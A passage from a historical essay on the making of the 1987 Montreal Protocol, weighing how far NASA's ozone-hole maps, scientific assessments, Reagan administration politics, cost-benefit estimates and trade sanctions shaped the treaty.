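The maps next appeared in the assessment itself, three volumes published in 1986 and known as the Blue Books. In *Interview with Robert Watson* (Grundmann, 2015), a conversation from the mid-1990s, Watson explained why he had wanted a single international report. Around 1980 there were at least six or seven separate assessments, and industry concentrated on the differences between them. Tuck, who worked for the British government, said he could not join a NASA project, so Watson brought in the World Meteorological Organization. By 1985 the sponsors also included UNEP and the British and German governments, and no sponsor could censor or review the text. A typical assessment had one or two hundred authors and about another hundred reviewers.

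Publication in such a report made the maps much harder to dismiss as NASA publicity. Several appeared in colour in the third volume, but the text was less dramatic. The Blue Books used the phrase "ozone hole" only in connection with the eruption of El Chichón and unusual air circulation linked to El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific. A delegate leafing through them would have found the alarming maps alongside natural explanations for what they showed.

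Watson also showed the maps to officials in person. When Grundmann asked whether he had influenced European politicians this way, Watson said yes. He said he could present the satellite data "in a very, very vivid way", and that together with the ground readings they "did indeed have an effect". He said the discovery had been "irrelevant on paper" for the American government, which had already decided what to push for, but he believed it was very important for the Europeans. He called this "a very personal deduction".

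A delegate quoted anonymously in a 1997 German article by Grundmann remembered Watson showing pictures of the ozone hole at the beginning of the negotiations in Montreal. The delegate compared this to a judge striking a remark from the record after the jury has heard it: "You can strike it from the record but it's in their brain." Mark Schoeberl, a NASA scientist, had animated the maps with an automatic camera by late 1985, and the historians think it likely that Watson showed the resulting film too, but they cite no witness.

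The delegate's comparison is the best explanation of how people could be influenced by something they had agreed to ignore. But the evidence for it is thin. It consists of what two people told one sociologist years later, and neither named a government that changed its position because of a map. The timing is also uncertain. If the delegate meant the final meeting in September 1987, the pictures came after nine months of formal negotiation.

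Watson says he tried to make clear that scientists had not proved that humans caused the hole. He thought that if governments justified the treaty by blaming the hole on chlorine and bromine and were wrong, "it would backfire completely". He also avoided recommending policy while he chaired the assessment, although he recalled suggesting at least a global freeze and a cut of about 20 per cent when John Chafee pressed him at a Senate hearing. The historians doubt that he was as neutral as he intended, given how often he showed the maps. But he could have described the maps accurately while knowing what effect they would have.

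The maps showed more ozone depletion than there really was, but nobody at the talks could have known this. Watson had set up a panel in 1986 to resolve conflicts between the satellite data from TOMS and the records from ground stations, but it found the error only months after the signing. The hole itself was not in doubt, because readings from Halley showed it too.

### What television viewers and newspaper readers saw

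To find out what the wider public saw, the historians searched television archives in France, Germany, Switzerland and the United States. Grundmann and others had already studied the newspapers, but most large newspapers still printed in black and white. Most households in rich Western countries had a colour television (66.4 per cent in France at the end of 1984). The historians found that broadcasters in these countries used NASA's films several times before the treaty was signed, in both news bulletins and science programmes.

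The American science series *Nova* aired an episode about the ozone hole, "The Hole in the Sky", on 24 February 1987. Channel 4 showed it in Britain on 3 September, thirteen days before the signing of the Montreal Protocol. CBS had covered ozone in a children's news programme in 1986, and the French programme *C'est la vie* did so in April 1987.

In March 1987 the meteorologist Jörg Kachelmann, presenting a Swiss science programme, set the Antarctic pictures beside a graph of falling ozone over Arosa in Switzerland. Hans-Ulrich Dütsch, who ran the Arosa measurements, told viewers that a human cause was more and more likely and that politicians had to act quickly. The programme gave an estimate that skin cancer would rise by 12 to 24 per cent. Kachelmann also pointed out that shoppers could avoid products labelled as containing CFCs. The historians found that other programmes also combined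 the distant hole with local danger and personal advice. They see a drawback in the advice, which can draw attention away from regulating industry.

The first still maps had a red and yellow centre, but NASA used two colour schemes for the films between 1985 and 1987, and both showed the lowest ozone values in blue and violet. Most television viewers therefore probably first saw a blue or violet hole, and any alarm they felt came less from the colours than from the movement of the patch as it formed and swirled over the Pole every spring. French news programmes also showed the films alongside photographs of the whole Earth. *Satellite images as tools of visual diplomacy* lists ten French broadcasts that used such photographs or animated globes, but four of them went out after the signing, too late to affect it.

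The pictures were less prominent in print. The historians went through every issue of the British magazine *New Scientist* from late May 1985 to mid-September 1987 and found that all its ozone articles took the threat seriously and argued for a strict treaty, but none included a picture of the hole. This is awkward for their thesis, since journalists could evidently reach that conclusion without showing readers a map. *Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, put a scientist and an ice shelf on its cover in August 1987. The hole itself did not appear on the cover until November, with a line about the complexity of the science. The historians attribute this to the society's close ties with the chemical industry.

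The historians acknowledge that only a handful of pictures and films came out before the signing, and that coverage of ozone was modest even in the United States, where it was heaviest. The public paid more attention to a flu epidemic, the Challenger explosion, the Chernobyl disaster and city smog. The historians also accept that nobody can measure how much the pictures pressured negotiators. They argue that the pictures mattered far more than their number suggests because they reached many different audiences at the right time. That judgement is reasonable, but the archives can only show that people had the chance to see the pictures.

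Newspaper coverage was also weakest in the European Community, the party that had to be persuaded. Grundmann (2002), in *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists*, counted only two reports in the German press in the weeks before the Protocol, against eight articles in the *New York Times* alone. Winfried Lang, an Austrian diplomat at the talks, wrote that the American delegation kept in constant touch with the media to build public expectations that would move the reluctant Europeans. He could not say whether this worked or whether the Europeans had changed their minds on their own.

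There are some signs that public pressure affected the British government. American environmentalists obtained television interviews, press articles and parliamentary questions in Britain in early 1987, and in April the government asked the US State Department to restrain them. The request shows that the government felt some pressure, but that pressure came from campaigners, and there is no indication that they relied on the ozone maps. If the pictures did influence the Europeans, they more likely did so through Watson's presentations than through public opinion.

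### MacKenzie's objection

Debora MacKenzie, a journalist who wanted a treaty, wrote a sharp criticism of the *Nova* film in *New Scientist* on the day Channel 4 showed it. She accepted that the ozone hole was real and that people might have caused it, but she thought it was the wrong place to start. The role of CFCs over most of the globe, she wrote, was "much better observed and understood than this amazing singularity", which might have nothing to do with them. She joked that starting there at least gave an excuse for shots of penguins, but said the penguins diverted attention from the damage that CFCs were doing to ozone worldwide. She thought it was too early to legislate on the basis of measurements from the South Pole, but that governments already knew enough to agree on an ambitious protocol.

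Her objection exposes a weakness in using the hole as an argument. The pictures drew attention to the place where scientists were least sure of the cause, and a natural explanation would have discredited the campaign, as Watson also feared. But she overstated how well scientists had observed the damage elsewhere. They understood the basic chemistry and had found CFCs in the stratosphere, but evidence of a winter loss over the northern hemisphere had only begun to appear in 1986. Antarctica was the only place with a large and undisputed fall in ozone. Interest in the hole also did not have to distract people from the rest of the world. The Swiss programme, for example, moved from Antarctica to Arosa.

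Because MacKenzie had written that the unexpectedness of the hole called for extra caution, the historians conclude that even critical journalists added to the sense of crisis. This reasoning is too convenient, because if praise and criticism of the pictures both count as signs of their influence, nothing in the press could count against that influence. MacKenzie also wrote that governments should be very cautious even if there were no hole over Antarctica, because the older science was reason enough. The American delegation took a similar view. According to a volume from the National Academies Press, its position at Montreal assumed that nobody knew what had caused the hole.

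## The case that the treaty was negotiated without the ozone hole

Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, wrote that the delegates knew about the ozone hole but chose to ignore it because no theory could yet explain it. The United States pressed for this approach and the other delegations went along. Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, later wrote that all the records of the talks, and the scientific advice the delegates received, fit this account. Popular histories, by contrast, tend to present the hole as the starting point for the treaty. In the IISD brief, for instance, its discovery spurs governments to move from the Vienna Convention to binding limits.

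The reason was caution about what scientists might find next. Benedick told the Senate that most of them considered the hole an anomaly, because it did not match the models and might have had a natural cause. A treaty justified by the hole could have collapsed if an expedition had traced the loss to unusual winds. Robert Watson also feared this, even while he was informally showing officials the maps. A treaty that made no claim about Antarctica could survive that finding, and later proof that chlorine was to blame would strengthen it.

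The dates also support Benedick. In March 1985, two months before the British paper, the Vienna conference adopted the resolution that allowed UNEP to start talks on a protocol, as EARTH Magazine's *September 16, 1987* points out. UNEP's Governing Council followed with its own decision on 23 May, a week after the paper appeared in *Nature*, but hardly anyone had noticed the paper by then. Governments had therefore agreed to negotiate before the hole became news, though they had not agreed on what the protocol should contain.

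While delegates finished the treaty text, scientists were flying instruments over Antarctica in a converted U-2 spy plane and other aircraft. They announced their first results on 30 September 1987, two weeks after the signing. Governments that thought the cause of the hole was decisive could have waited a few weeks for those results.

Documents from the time are better evidence than anyone's memory. In June 1987 the Domestic Policy Council, a committee of the American cabinet, sent President Reagan a memo asking him to decide the country's position. Its summary of the science covers model forecasts, skin cancer, cataracts, and damage to crops and marine life, but the memo never mentions Antarctica. That omission would be very odd if the hole had been the main argument for a treaty inside the government. In the treaty's preamble, the parties likewise recognise that emissions "can significantly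 deplete" ozone but do not refer to any measured loss.

Although the delegates could control which evidence they argued from, they were still exposed to news about the ozone hole before they met in Montreal. On 30 July 1987 a team from the State University of New York wrote in *Nature* that its Antarctic measurements left "little doubt" that chlorine was involved. On 6 September the London *Observer* ran the headline "Cancer-Causing Hole in the Sky Is Man-Made", which Haas cites in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*.

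### Forecasts of growth

The delegates argued from forecasts of what CFCs would do to ozone around the world if people used more of them every year, rather than from the hole. Economists projected emissions, and modellers calculated how much chlorine would reach the stratosphere and how much ozone it would destroy. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then estimated the extra ultraviolet light and the resulting deaths from skin cancer, as far ahead as 2165. Each step used the results of the one before, so an error in the emissions forecast carried through to the estimate of deaths.

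The assumed growth in emissions mattered a great deal. The models showed no global loss for at least twenty years at existing emissions, yet the Domestic Policy Council told Reagan that most scientists expected significant depletion by 2040 unless the world acted. Part of the difference is simply the longer period, and part is growth. At the two growth rates that Haas mentions, 1.2 and 2.5 per cent a year, emissions over the 53 years from 1987 to 2040 would multiply by:

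1.012⁵³ ≈ 1.9

1.025⁵³ ≈ 3.7

A limit that only stopped the growth would therefore prevent much of the forecast harm. The models also let delegates compare proposals. In 1987 UNEP convened scientists to compare how different models responded to the same strategies for controlling CFCs. The models might all have been wrong, but delegates could use them to see roughly what a freeze or a cut of a given size would achieve, which a map of the Antarctic ozone hole could not show.

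In a 2001 address to the American Physical Society, Benedick called the science of the time speculative. He also said that the probable consequences of ozone loss were "strikingly clear" to the negotiators. These statements are consistent because scientists could not say how much ozone would disappear or when, but they were much surer that a large loss would let through more ultraviolet light everywhere and that people would die of it.

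### An assessment that both sides had paid for

Forecasts had existed since 1974 without producing a treaty, so Benedick has to explain why delegates accepted them in 1987. He credits the international assessment *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, known as the Blue Books, which Watson chaired. About 150 scientists worked on it for more than a year under American leadership, producing nearly 1,100 pages of text and 86 of references. Benedick calls it the most ambitious study of the stratosphere attempted up to then.

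The report's sponsors probably mattered more than its size. A European minister had little reason to defer to a national body such as the US National Academy of Sciences, whose estimates had swung so widely. But the Commission of the European Communities, which spoke for the main opponents of controls, had co-sponsored the new assessment. Its officials could still argue about costs, but they could hardly dismiss the report as American propaganda.

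The assessment gave the talks an agreed description of what scientists knew and did not know. Benedick considers this a precondition for any deal between governments whose opening positions seemed impossible to reconcile. He is probably right that the talks needed it, but nothing in the Blue Books required a cut of 50 per cent rather than 20. The assessment did not recommend action, and much of it was inconvenient for those who wanted governments to act. For example, it was one of Benedick's sources for the decrease in UV-B at the ground. It also contained the coloured maps of Antarctica, so delegates who relied on it had images of the hole available, whatever they had decided about using the hole in the talks.

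### The people who carried the science

Haas focused mainly on the people who used the documents. He conducted more than 35 interviews between 1988 and 1990 in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi, where UNEP has its headquarters, and read files from UNEP and the US State Department. His "epistemic community" included Watson and Stolarski among the scientists, Mostafa Tolba, who ran UNEP, Lee Thomas, who headed the EPA, and Benedick himself. They trusted the science and agreed that governments should act before it was complete.

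According to Haas, members of the network collected information and passed it to governments and manufacturers. They also persuaded individual officials, and some members held posts through which decisions had to pass. He argues that their greatest success was influencing the United States and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs. Once both had changed course, every other government and company faced a different situation. Even a European ministry that had never heard of the network had to respond to what the Americans were now proposing.

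This account fits well with a deliberate decision to leave out the hole. People convinced by the chemistry of CFCs before 1985 had good reason to keep a risky argument about Antarctica out of a case they already thought was strong. A scientist who worked with a campaign group told Haas that the opponents were "Martians", with different values.

The network may not deserve so much of the credit, though. Haas interviewed people after they had won, and success makes it easy to remember one's own part as decisive. The network also included the man who was showing officials the maps, so its influence is not evidence that the maps had none. And not every official scientific body took its side. When the Domestic Policy Council listed its members' views in June 1987, only the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy opposed scheduling even a 20 per cent cut.

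### From December 1986 to the draft of April 1987

Formal talks began in December 1986. According to a White House paper from the Reagan Library (2024), the United States called for an early freeze on the combined emissions of the most damaging substances, followed by long-term cuts that might reach 95 per cent and leave only uses without a commercial substitute. Under this proposal, regular scientific reviews could change the schedule or the list of chemicals in either direction.

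The European Community, then twelve countries, again led the opposition. Benedick, whose account of the Europeans is hostile, says that company executives often sat on official delegations, and that his team once came across a Community negotiating instruction drafted on Atochem's letterhead. He also says that in 1985 the British government stopped paying for the Antarctic research that had found the hole, for "obvious political motives", and that American chemical manufacturers replaced the funding because they wanted the uncertainty resolved one way or the other. He infers the political motives and offers no document to support them.

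Most other governments were indifferent. An Indian diplomat told Benedick early on that ozone depletion was a "rich man's problem" and needed a rich man's solution. India sent only observers to the final conference.

About thirty countries met in Vienna in February 1987 for a second session. After a third session, the chairman issued a draft dated 30 April, which followed the structure the Americans had proposed. It contained a freeze at 1986 levels, a cut of 20 per cent a few years later, and then a further cut of 30 per cent of the 1986 amount. Together the cuts would halve the use of CFCs, which was well short of 95 per cent but still far from what the Community had wanted in Vienna two years earlier.

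The European Community's position depended partly on its internal politics. Haas explains that a committee of three countries first worked out the common position. These were the past, present and next chairs of the Community's environment ministers, and the chair rotated every six months. Britain, the most reluctant of the large members, had held it in the second half of 1986, so it left the committee in the middle of 1987. The remaining countries could then support stricter controls, although Britain could still block them in the full council, which worked by consensus. West Germany was moving towards stricter controls, and by May *Nature* was reporting on its plans to eliminate CFCs by 2000. None of this had much to do with Antarctica, at least directly, and the rotation would have taken place whatever anyone had found there.

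### Hats, sunglasses and the cabinet

The American position nearly collapsed in a dispute within the Reagan administration. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, traces the dispute through the Domestic Policy Council, which Attorney General Edwin Meese chaired with Interior Secretary Donald Hodel as co-chair. Hodel and his allies, including officials in the Commerce Department and the White House budget office, thought the State Department and the EPA had committed the country to too much.

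Days before the Vienna session in February, Paul Gigot, a *Wall Street Journal* editorial writer then working at the White House, put their doubts in a memo. He asked whether the administration had ever decided that the science justified a phase-down. He preferred a freeze and warned that the administration might end up allied with Germany's Green Party. Opponents like Gigot, who were looking for a weak point in the science, made it dangerous for the State Department to use the hole.

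The council met on 20 May to settle the matter and failed. Benedick (1987) wrote of "deep agency divisions" in a briefing memo, *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*. Hodel apparently made the suggestion he is remembered for at this meeting. The Los Angeles Times' *Suggests Wearing Hats, Sunscreen Instead of Saving Ozone Layer* reported that he wanted the administration to consider a public awareness campaign for hats, sunglasses and sun cream as one possible alternative to limits on CFCs. Environmentalists and other officials attacked the idea within hours of its becoming public, according to TIME's *Don Hodel's Ray-Ban Plan*, and Hodel replied that it was only one of several options.

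His defence was accurate but incomplete. The first newspaper report had also described it as one option, but he was offering it in place of a treaty that his own government was negotiating. Hats and sunglasses would also have done nothing for crops or marine life. Benedick says the opponents tried to have him removed as chief negotiator, and that ridicule from Congress, scientists, the press and the White House helped bring Reagan to a decision. The joke worked because many people already took ozone loss seriously. The maps on their televisions may have contributed to that, though nobody has shown that they did.

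After the failed meeting, Secretary of State George Shultz wrote to Meese, warning that backing away now could reopen the whole negotiation. He wanted the question to go to the president at once. Meese answered the next day that every interested member of the cabinet should have a say. The State Department also argued, more from law than from science, that without a treaty the courts would probably force the EPA to restrict CFCs in the United States alone, under the Clean Air Act of 1977, and American companies would bear costs that their competitors escaped. The Senate had also passed a resolution calling for an automatic 50 per cent cut.

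Unexpected support came from the president's Council of Economic Advisers. In *Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), its notes for the cabinet-level meeting of 18 June, the members admitted that they had begun as sceptics, and they compared environmentalists to the boy who cried wolf. But after weighing costs and benefits, they found that a freeze and a 20 per cent cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths in the United States, with benefits exceeding costs by roughly 100 to 1. The further 30 per cent cut would prevent another 78,700 deaths and also appeared worth its cost.

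The models had changed too much in the previous ten years to justify estimates to the nearest hundred deaths. But even if the advisers had overstated the benefits tenfold, the benefits of the freeze and first cut would still have exceeded the costs by 10 to 1. The figures also help explain the cabinet's dispute. The freeze and the 20 per cent cut accounted for about 93 per cent of the lives saved, so an official could accept both and still think the last 30 per cent could wait. The analysis depended on forecasts of global ozone loss, and in the National Security Archive's description of these documents, neither side based its argument on Antarctica.

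The decisive memo set out each agency's preferences, and all of them supported a freeze. Only the State Department and the EPA wanted the final 30 per cent cut to happen automatically unless two-thirds of the parties voted to stop it. Six agencies wanted it to happen only if a majority voted for it, and three wanted no further cut scheduled. Governments that disliked the cut would need a two-thirds vote to stop it under the automatic version, but under the majority version they would only have to keep it from getting a majority.

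After the meeting on 18 June, Reagan wrote in his diary, "Right now I don't have the answers." By 24 June he had initialled the automatic version, which only two agencies supported. On the four questions where the Interior and State Departments disagreed, he chose State's option every time. The Archive's claim that he rejected every option Interior supported is slightly too strong, because Interior also supported the trade restrictions he approved and several unanimous proposals.

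Reagan's formal instructions followed in a two-page memo. El Jawhari, Gordon and colleagues (2025) read its aim as an effective global agreement on politically and economically realistic terms (*Memo Review of President Reagan's memo to Domestic Policy Council Members, 06/25/1987*). The White House did not publicise the decision, and it is still unclear why Reagan made it. Benedick gave most of the credit to Shultz's private interventions. The Archive also cites the economists' analysis and the Iran-Contra hearings, which had weakened the administration's conservatives that month.

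### What the governments signed

The Austrian diplomat Winfried Lang presided over the final conference, held in Montreal from 14 to 16 September 1987. Fifty-five states and the European Community took part. The draft protocol was in its seventh revision, and even its title still had brackets around the names of the substances, marking words not yet agreed.

The text they adopted appears in UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1987). It covers five CFCs and three halons. For each country it limits both production and consumption, which it defines as production plus imports minus exports, so a country that buys all its CFCs abroad also has to cut. The schedule was close to what Reagan had approved, but the cuts came later:

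| Step, compared with 1986 levels | American position, June 1987 | Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs frozen | One or two years after the treaty takes effect | From 1 July 1989 |
| Halons frozen | Same as CFCs | From 1 January 1992 |
| CFCs down to 80 per cent | About 1992 | From 1 July 1993 |
| CFCs down to 50 per cent | About 1996 | From 1 July 1998 |

The dates of the two freezes are based on the treaty taking effect on 1 January 1989, as it did. The last cut would happen automatically unless two-thirds of the parties, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, voted against it. The treaty kept the American formula in a form that made the cut even harder to stop.

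The treaty does not limit each CFC separately. A country multiplies the tonnage of each substance by a number for how strongly it destroys ozone and adds up the results:

total = (tonnes of substance 1 × its factor) + (tonnes of substance 2 × its factor) + …

The factor is 1.0 for CFC-11 and CFC-12 and 0.8 for CFC-113, a solvent. A country could therefore meet the same target by giving up 10 tonnes of CFC-11 or 12.5 tonnes of CFC-113. The American Defense and Commerce departments had wanted to exempt CFC-113 from the cuts because some military uses had no substitute. They did not need an exemption under this formula, since the United States could keep using CFC-113 and cut other CFCs instead. Halons have a separate total. Halon-1301, with a factor of 10, is the most destructive substance on the list.

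Other clauses dealt with particular governments' objections. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg of the listed chemicals per person a year could delay every step by ten years. European Community members could meet their consumption limits jointly. A country could add to its 1986 baseline the output of factories that were already under construction and had been provided for in its national legislation before 1987, a provision that suited the Soviet Union's planned economy. Producers could exceed their production limits by 10 per cent, or 15 per cent at the last stage, partly to supply developing countries. The treaty restricted trade with countries that did not join. It also allowed the parties to revise the limits after expert reviews, the first in 1990 and the rest at least every four years. The parties later used this power to tighten the limits.

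Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed the protocol on 16 September 1987, according to the signature dates listed by InforMEA, the United Nations portal for environmental treaties. Citéco's *Montreal Protocol*, a page from the French museum of economics, gives the same count. EARTH Magazine gives 46 for that day, but that is the total after another 21 signatures were added before the signing period closed on 15 September 1988. The Environment & Society Portal gives 48, which does not match the total for any date on the list. Reagan's diary mentions an agreement with "23 Nations", which is correct if he was not counting his own.

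More than half of the states at the conference therefore went home without signing. One of them was the Soviet Union, whose delegate said his government still had to study the legal basis of clauses written in the last few days. It signed at the end of December. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Europeans OK Pact to Limit Ozone-Destroying Chemicals*, ratification by eight European countries and the Community in December 1988 ensured that the treaty would take effect on 1 January. The same report dates the 20 per cent cut to 1992, but the treaty text sets it for July 1993.

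### Preventive action

Benedick calls the treaty "preventive action on a global scale" and contrasts it with earlier environmental agreements, which responded to harm that had already happened. In 1987 nobody had evidence of ozone loss over the places where most people live that would have convinced a sceptical government. The companies and consumers who would pay for the limits could object, while many of the people the limits would protect had not been born. Governments accepted the costs because they judged the risk of waiting to be greater. In the preamble they described the limits as "precautionary measures".

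The description is fair if the delegates set the hole aside. If the hole motivated them, the treaty was at least partly a response to damage that scientists had already measured, and it looks much more like the agreements Benedick contrasts it with. His case therefore depends on the delegates' reasons, but the written record covers only their arguments.

Benedick later cited Antarctica as a reason to act early. The natural level of chlorine there was about 0.6 parts per billion, and it rose for decades without any visible effect on ozone. Then it passed about 2 parts per billion and the springtime ozone collapsed, with no small loss beforehand to serve as a warning. The drawback of leaving the hole out was that the delegates' models contained no such threshold. Scientists later concluded that holding chlorine and bromine at their existing levels would make the Antarctic loss permanent. CFCs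 last for decades, so even halving emissions would allow chlorine to go on rising for a long time. The limit the delegates chose suited the slow, global loss in their forecasts but was far too weak for the loss already happening in Antarctica.

Benedick's account also does not fully explain the timing. The theory, the forecasts and much of Haas's network already existed in March 1985, when governments in Vienna would not accept any limits. Two and a half years later, many of the same governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs. The international assessment came out in between, but so did the British paper and NASA's maps. In September 1986, three months before the formal talks began, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a US coalition of about 500 companies that made or used CFCs, also announced that it would now accept international controls.

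## The case that costs and substitutes decided the outcome

Scholars who study the economics of the treaty emphasize industry's change of position in 1986, when the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy accepted international controls. In their account, governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs because doing so was cheap, and the largest producers went along because they expected to sell the replacements. The strongest version of this argument is that neither the 1974 theory nor the 1985 maps could have brought about a treaty if the controls had been expensive.

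### What the treaty was worth to the United States

In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares the Montreal Protocol with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases. Almost every country joined the ozone treaty and complied with it. The United States refused to ratify Kyoto, and many countries that ratified it were failing to meet their obligations. Sunstein argues that American decisions largely determined both outcomes, and that both times the government acted broadly in line with the country's own costs and benefits.

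For ozone he relies on EPA estimates from the time, which he takes from *Environment and Statecraft*, a book on treaties by the economist Scott Barrett. The money is in billions of 1985 dollars:

| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs to the United States | – | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | – | 1,352 | 3,554 |
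| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

The benefits come from deaths and illness avoided. Without controls, the EPA projected more than five million skin cancer deaths by 2165 and more than 25 million cases of cataract. Halving CFCs would reduce those numbers to about 200,000 and two million. For each dollar spent, the country would get back:

acting alone: 1,373 ÷ 21 ≈ $65

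under the treaty: 3,575 ÷ 21 ≈ $170

If the United States alone cut its CFCs, ozone loss in 2050 would be about a third smaller, but by 2100 growing emissions elsewhere would have erased nearly all of that gain. The EPA still valued the lives saved in the meantime at far more than the $21 billion the cuts would cost. If other countries joined, Americans would gain another $2.2 trillion at no extra cost. The government could therefore justify its own cuts without a treaty, but it had a strong reason to press for one.

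These numbers are less certain than they look. The totals run to 2165, so they depend heavily on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which economists mark down future benefits. At 2 per cent a year, a benefit a century away counts for about 14 per cent of its full value, and at 5 per cent it counts for less than 1 per cent. Sunstein acknowledges that the government chose a relatively low rate. The EPA also expected the cuts to save more than four times as many lives as the Council of Economic Advisers did. Reagan can hardly have seen the table in this form, because the treaty's final terms did not exist when he made his decision in June 1987. But Sunstein's argument depends only on officials having believed that the treaty was a good bargain. The council had told the cabinet that the benefits of the first cuts exceeded the costs by roughly 100 to 1, and Sunstein knows of no systematic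 analysis from the late 1980s that concluded against the treaty.

The table is hard to reconcile with the idea that low costs decided the outcome, though. With benefits estimated at 65 times the costs, American action would still have been worthwhile if the controls had cost ten times as much. The low cost mattered more to the politics, because it left few people with a strong reason to fight the controls. Sunstein thinks it weakened both public and private resistance, and he points out how easily Americans had given up spray cans. Another $190 billion would hardly have changed the national balance, but particular companies and their customers would have had to pay it, and the cabinet came close to abandoning the treaty even at the lower cost.

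Sunstein thinks that the discovery of the ozone hole, along with the fear of skin cancer, also influenced how officials and citizens informally judged the benefits. If he is right, the maps of the hole helped people believe in benefits that the EPA had estimated from forecasts alone.

He contrasts the Montreal Protocol with Kyoto. Prominent estimates suggested that Kyoto would cost the United States far more than it gained, and some suggested that the country would lose even if every party complied. Europe and the United States had also swapped sides. Britain had resisted limits on CFCs, which its chemical company ICI exported, but became one of the keenest supporters of limits on greenhouse gases. Robert Reinstein, an American trade official who negotiated several articles of the Montreal Protocol, gives a partial explanation in an oral history published by ADST, which records diplomats'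 recollections. Germany had absorbed East Germany, whose emissions were falling, and Britain had moved away from coal for reasons unrelated to the climate, so Europeans could promise cuts that had partly happened already. Costs can explain the swap in a way that a general European concern for the environment cannot.

But the two treaties differ in more than cost. Ozone loss had a hole that could be shown on television, and it threatened people with a disease they knew and feared. Sunstein himself says that a harm people can easily picture is more likely to change their behaviour, and he finds no parallel in the case of climate change. The problem that was cheap to fix also had the vivid signal, so nobody can tell from this comparison whether the cost or the signal mattered more. Daniel Magraw, responding to a 2008 version of Sunstein's article, objects that the article plays down significant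 differences between the problems, and he doubts that cost-benefit analysis is a reliable method.

### Making it costly to stay out

The American calculation does not explain why a smaller country would join. A country with a small share of world emissions gets almost the same ozone layer whether it cuts or not, and it saves money by not cutting. It might even profit from other countries' restraint, as Reinstein illustrates with refrigerators. The early substitutes were more expensive and slightly less efficient, so refrigerators that used them needed thicker walls. A country outside the treaty could keep making the old kind and undersell everyone else. Economists call this leakage, because production and emissions move to wherever the rules do not apply. Reinstein was thinking of Korea, which was industrialising fast and had sent no one to the talks, although the Americans had tried hard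 to get it to come.

He argued for restricting trade with non-members in three stages, covering first the chemicals, then products that contained them, such as refrigerators, and finally products made with them, such as electronics washed in CFC solvents. Delegates had still not agreed during the first week in Montreal, so the chairman asked the American and Finnish negotiators to settle it over lunch, and a roomful of other delegations joined them. They agreed to ban trade in the chemicals, draw up a list of products later, and study whether the third stage was feasible. Experts eventually decided it was not, according to *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009), a pamphlet Barrett wrote for the British think tank Policy Exchange.

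An example with invented numbers shows how such a ban changes a country's choice. Suppose ten identical countries use CFCs. Cutting CFC use costs a country 3, and each country that cuts gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. Without a trade ban, a country that cuts pays 3 and gets back 1 from its own cut, so it is 2 better off not cutting, whatever the others do. But if no country cuts, each gets 0, and if all ten cut, each gets 10 − 3 = 7. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country's best choice leaves all of them worse off than if they had all cut.

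Now add a ban that costs each country 1 for every country on the other side of it. If *k* of the other nine countries have joined, the tenth gets:

join: (*k* + 1) − 3 − (9 − *k*) = 2*k* − 11

stay out: *k* − *k* = 0

| Others who have joined | Join, no ban | Stay out, no ban | Join, with ban | Stay out, with ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 | −11 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
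| 9 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |

With the ban, a country does best to stay out if five or fewer others have joined, and to join if six or more have. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, explains that trade sanctions can make joining a treaty resemble a coordination game, in which each country wants to do what the others are doing, even though the problem the treaty addresses is still a prisoner's dilemma.

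Real countries are not equal, which probably helped. Industrial countries accounted for about 90 per cent of CFC use in 1987, so once the United States and the European Community had agreed, most of the market was inside the treaty and a country like Korea faced something close to the bottom row. Differences in size also help explain a disagreement between the two scholars. Barrett lists the ozone layer among the problems that resemble a prisoner's dilemma, while Sunstein says it was not one, because the United States and some others gained by acting alone. Sunstein's description suits those countries, whose own cuts would be worth more than 3 to them in the example, and Barrett's suits countries that would not gain by acting alone.

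A trade ban also has to be believable, because members lose trade too. Barrett thinks the Montreal Protocol's ban was, because governments worried about leakage would have wanted to shut out cheap foreign goods anyway. He and Reinstein agree that the members never had to use it, so its effect is hard to prove. Barrett's closest parallel, in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), is an ordinary trade dispute. The United States put tariffs on steel in 2002, and the World Trade Organization ruled against them. The European Union then prepared tariffs on goods such as citrus fruit from Florida, a state that had been fiercely contested in the previous presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect.

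In the ozone case, the trade ban was not enough on its own. China stayed out in the early years despite it, and Sunstein says developing countries needed payments before they would accept cuts. The parties set up a fund for these payments in 1990. The threat of lost trade helps explain why almost every country eventually joined, but it is a weaker explanation of why the Americans and Europeans settled on a 50 per cent cut in 1987.

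### DuPont and the price of substitutes

A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont was the largest. In the mid-1970s it had more than half of American capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study of the company's strategy to which DuPont officials gave their time. But after Americans stopped buying CFC sprays, the industry had more factories than it needed, and inflation-adjusted prices stayed flat for over a decade. Meanwhile, European companies went on selling CFCs for aerosols. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that American manufacturers lost 20 per cent of the global market because of the US ban on CFC aerosols.

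The substitutes looked like a better business than CFCs. DuPont projected that they would sell for 5 to 10 times as much as CFC-11 and CFC-12. They were difficult to make, and each needed an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars, which would limit competition to a few large chemical companies. Buyers of refrigerators and air conditioners would barely notice the increase, because the chemical was a small part of the price.

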